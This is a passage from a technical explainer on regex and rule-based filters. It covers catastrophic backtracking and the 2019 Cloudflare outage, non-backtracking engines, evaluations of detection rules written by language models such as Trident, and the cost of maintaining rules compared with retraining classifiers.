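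*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) measures this effect in a search feature, using runs of the letter "a" followed by an exclamation mark.

| Number of letters | Time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 ms |
| 20 | 6.5 ms |
| 25 | 208 ms |
| 30 | 6,655 ms |

At this rate, checking 40 letters would take nearly two hours. Anyone who can message a chatbot could stall a filter that uses such a regex.

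*PUFFERDOS* (2026), which describes a tool for finding these inputs, distinguishes two cases. The time can grow exponentially with the text's length when one repeated part contains another, as above. It grows more slowly, as a power of the length, when several repeated parts follow one another.

The slower kind of growth was enough to disrupt a large part of the web on 2 July 2019. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had released a new rule for detecting malicious scripts. The critical part was equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, which means anything, then anything again, then an equals sign, then anything. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports that the program takes 4,067 steps to find no match in a text of 20 x's, and real web requests are often much longer. The rule used up the processors that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's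 network, and websites that relied on the company returned errors for 27 minutes.

Cloudflare had followed much of the procedure described above. A colleague approved the rule, automatic tests confirmed that it blocked attacks and let harmless requests through, and Cloudflare ran it on live traffic without blocking anything. But the tests did not measure processor use, and a rule takes just as long to run when it isn't blocking. Cloudflare also released rules worldwide within seconds so that it could respond quickly to new attacks, while its other software went first to employees, then to a few non-paying customers, and later to everyone. A few weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against excessive processor use.

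After the outage, Cloudflare inspected all 3,868 of its rules and planned to move to RE2 or Rust's regex engine, neither of which backtracks. Both engines build on a method that Ken Thompson published in 1968, which reads the text once and records, after each character, every point in the regex that the match could have reached. *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (2026) gives the method's running time as proportional to the length of the regex multiplied by the length of the text, so doubling the text only doubles the time.

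These engines don't support backreferences, which require part of the text to repeat an earlier part, as in a search for doubled words. Rules for tokens and card numbers rarely need them. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) shows that backreferences can themselves cause slow matching, which is another reason to avoid them. An operator that has to keep a backtracking engine can limit message length and the time allowed for each match. If a match times out, the operator faces the same choice between failing open and failing closed.

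### Rules written by language models

Language models can write rules much faster than people can review them, so automatic checks matter more. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro reports of what 4,307 malicious programs did when run on an isolated machine. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules for recognising similar behaviour. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that ran correctly, matched the program each came from, finished within five minutes and flagged none of 7,006 harmless programs. One rejected rule flagged any program that changed internet proxy settings, which 158 harmless programs also did.

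The researchers then tested the remaining rules on programs from the following 12 months. Together, the rules caught 94.2% of the malicious programs but flagged 1.6% of the harmless ones. None of the rules had raised a false alarm in the first test, but each could still have had a false positive rate of up to 0.04% by the 3/*n* formula, and small rates add up over thousands of rules. An operator should therefore limit false alarms for the whole rule set as well as for each rule.

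Saul and colleagues also tried having Gemini review programs that matched only a few groups of similar rules. This reduced the false positive rate to 0.24% and recall to 93.6%.

Some other studies' tests reveal less about how the rules would work in practice. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) reports that its rules for network attacks detected 81.5% of attacks with no false alarms, but it measured detection on the same recorded attacks that the model had used to write the rules. *From IOCs to Regex* (2026) reports false positive rates of 1.5% or less for regexes that a model wrote from descriptions of attacks, but it counts matches with traces of the wrong attack, not false alarms on harmless traffic.

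*RulePilot* (2025) scores its model's rules partly by how closely their text resembles official rules and partly by another language model's judgment. Similar text is weak evidence that a rule works, since Composer's faulty rule needed only one more character to accept the new tokens. Bertiger and colleagues use a better test. They remove a human-written rule from the material their system can consult, give the system an email that the rule had caught, and run the rule it writes on a large set of labelled emails.

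Models can also write slow regexes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran four detection tools on the regexes in code that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 and 2024, and concluded that about a third could become extremely slow on some inputs. Current models may do better, and using a regex engine that doesn't backtrack removes the risk regardless of who wrote the regex.

Maiorano generates rules from fixed templates instead of with a language model, because a model may write a different rule for the same attack each time. This variation makes the process hard to reproduce, but it matters less to an operator that reviews and stores the finished rule.

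### Upkeep compared with retraining

| | Pattern rule | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it outdated | An issuer changes a format, or a new issuer appears | Users' or attackers' behaviour changes |
| How an operator can notice | Issuers' announcements, test keys, a sudden fall in matches | Labelling a fresh sample of traffic at intervals |
| How to repair it | Edit or add a rule | Label new examples and retrain |
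| What to test again | That rule, and any rule or exception that interacts with it | Every kind of text the classifier handles |

Repairing a single rule can greatly improve its precision. In May 2026, GitGuardian's *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.164* reported that changes to its detector for keys from Hunter, an email search service, had raised precision from about 9% to about 100%. For keys from Snyk, a security company, precision rose from about 40% to about 90%. These figures come from GitGuardian's own benchmarks, and the announcement doesn't report whether recall fell. They also show that a rule with 9% precision can remain in a commercial product until someone measures it.

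The work of maintaining rules grows with the number of formats they cover. GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates* (2026) lists 28 new detectors from 15 providers in March. GitGuardian's *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.165* (2026) added eight in June and revised several live checks because providers had changed their services. A company that filters only its own keys has far less to do and usually knows about a format change before it happens.

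Classifiers can lose accuracy even when no issuer changes anything. Saul and colleagues tested one that classifies programs by their file contents, and its F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. Monthly retraining kept its average at 0.978, but experts had to label new programs each time. The researchers built a system that takes a majority vote among the original classifier, the behaviour rules and Gemini, and it still scored 0.975 after a year without retraining.

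This doesn't prove that rules last longer than classifiers, because the rules examined what programs did and the classifier examined their files. Malware authors can disguise a file more easily than they can change what the program needs to do. A trained model that examined behaviour had an average F1 of 0.957, close to the 0.964 of the rules alone. What a filter examines may therefore affect its lifespan more than whether it uses rules or a trained model.
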